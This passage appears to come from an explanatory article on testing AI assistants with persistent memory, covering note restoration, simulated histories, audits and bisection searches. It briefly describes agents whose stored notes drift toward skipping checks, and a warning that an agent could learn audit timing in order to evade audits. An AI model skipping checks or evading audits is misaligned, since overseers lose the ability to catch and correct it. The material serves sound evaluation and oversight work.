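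A reset could also restore an earlier version of an assistant's notes instead of erasing them all. ChatGPT offers version history for saved memories on some plans. Users can export Claude's memory as a backup, and Anthropic is experimenting with a way to import it again. Restoring an earlier version removes later errors without losing everything, provided someone knows roughly when the errors began.

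### Testing an assistant with a past

Testers can create a simulated history by writing the notes themselves, as in PersistBench, or by running invented sessions in which the assistant writes its own. Writing the notes themselves takes less work and lets them try many different stores. Invented sessions also test what the assistant saves. In both cases, testers should freeze the store while they ask their questions, as Al-Tawaha and colleagues did.

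Single questions may be enough to test a given set of notes for leakage and sycophancy. Pulipaka and colleagues placed 150 of their questions at the end of conversations with a simulated user, some leading up to the question and others unrelated to it. Rates of both failures stayed close to those for single questions. However, single questions can't show how the notes would have developed over several months.

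A synthetic history may differ from a real one, mainly because its notes have not gone through the long selection that Mallen describes. Suppose 5 percent of an agent's notes encourage it to skip a check, and these notes are twice as likely as others to survive each weekly clean-up because they save time. If the agent adds no new notes, ten clean-ups multiply the odds that a surviving note encourages skipping by $2^{10}$, from 5:95 to about 54:1, so such notes make up about 98 percent of the store. A tester who copied the mix of newly written notes would include only 5 percent.

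PersistBench's histories are also tidier than real ones, because the added memories were meant not to interfere with those being tested. Real notes can contradict or qualify one another. Replaying real messages partly avoids this problem, but if the assistant's answer differs from the original one, the user's next message may no longer make sense.

Companies can also repeat their tests while an assistant is in use. These audits take staff and computing time, and Mallen points out that the auditing team may already be busy with the next model. The audits also raise a privacy problem if auditors have to read users' notes. Kasneci and Kasneci suggest measuring how often injected content spreads to later sessions, which testers could do by planting harmless false notes in test accounts.

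Suppose testers audit the store every $n$ sessions and each audit catches a bad note with probability $d$. If bad notes appear at random times, the average note lasts

$$n\left(\frac{1}{d} - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

sessions before an audit catches it. With an audit every 100 sessions, that is 50 sessions if the audits catch everything and 150 if they catch half. Clearing the store every 100 sessions also gives an average of 50, without anyone having to detect the note. Audits keep the good notes, however, and can reveal why a bad one appeared.

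An agent with memory might learn when audits happen or what they look like, and DeChant warns that it could use this knowledge to evade them. Testers can make this harder by varying the timing and running the audit on a copy of the assistant, then discarding the copy so that the original has no memory of the test.

DeChant also calls for tests that compare models with and without memory. Memory is supposed to change some answers, so testers have to judge whether each change helps. Giving a third copy of the model unrelated notes of the same length can help them tell whether a dangerous answer comes from the content of the notes or from the amount of text.

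ChatGPT users can try a rough version of this comparison by asking the same question several times in temporary chats with and without personalization. This doesn't fully isolate the effect of memory, because turning off personalization also turns off custom instructions and plugins.

If the notes cause a bad answer, testers can look for the source by removing half of them and asking again. When a single note is the cause, repeating this with the half that contains it takes eight rounds to find it among 256 notes, though each round may need several answers because the model's replies vary. The search is harder when the fault comes from a combination of notes, or when consolidation has copied the same false claim into several of them.
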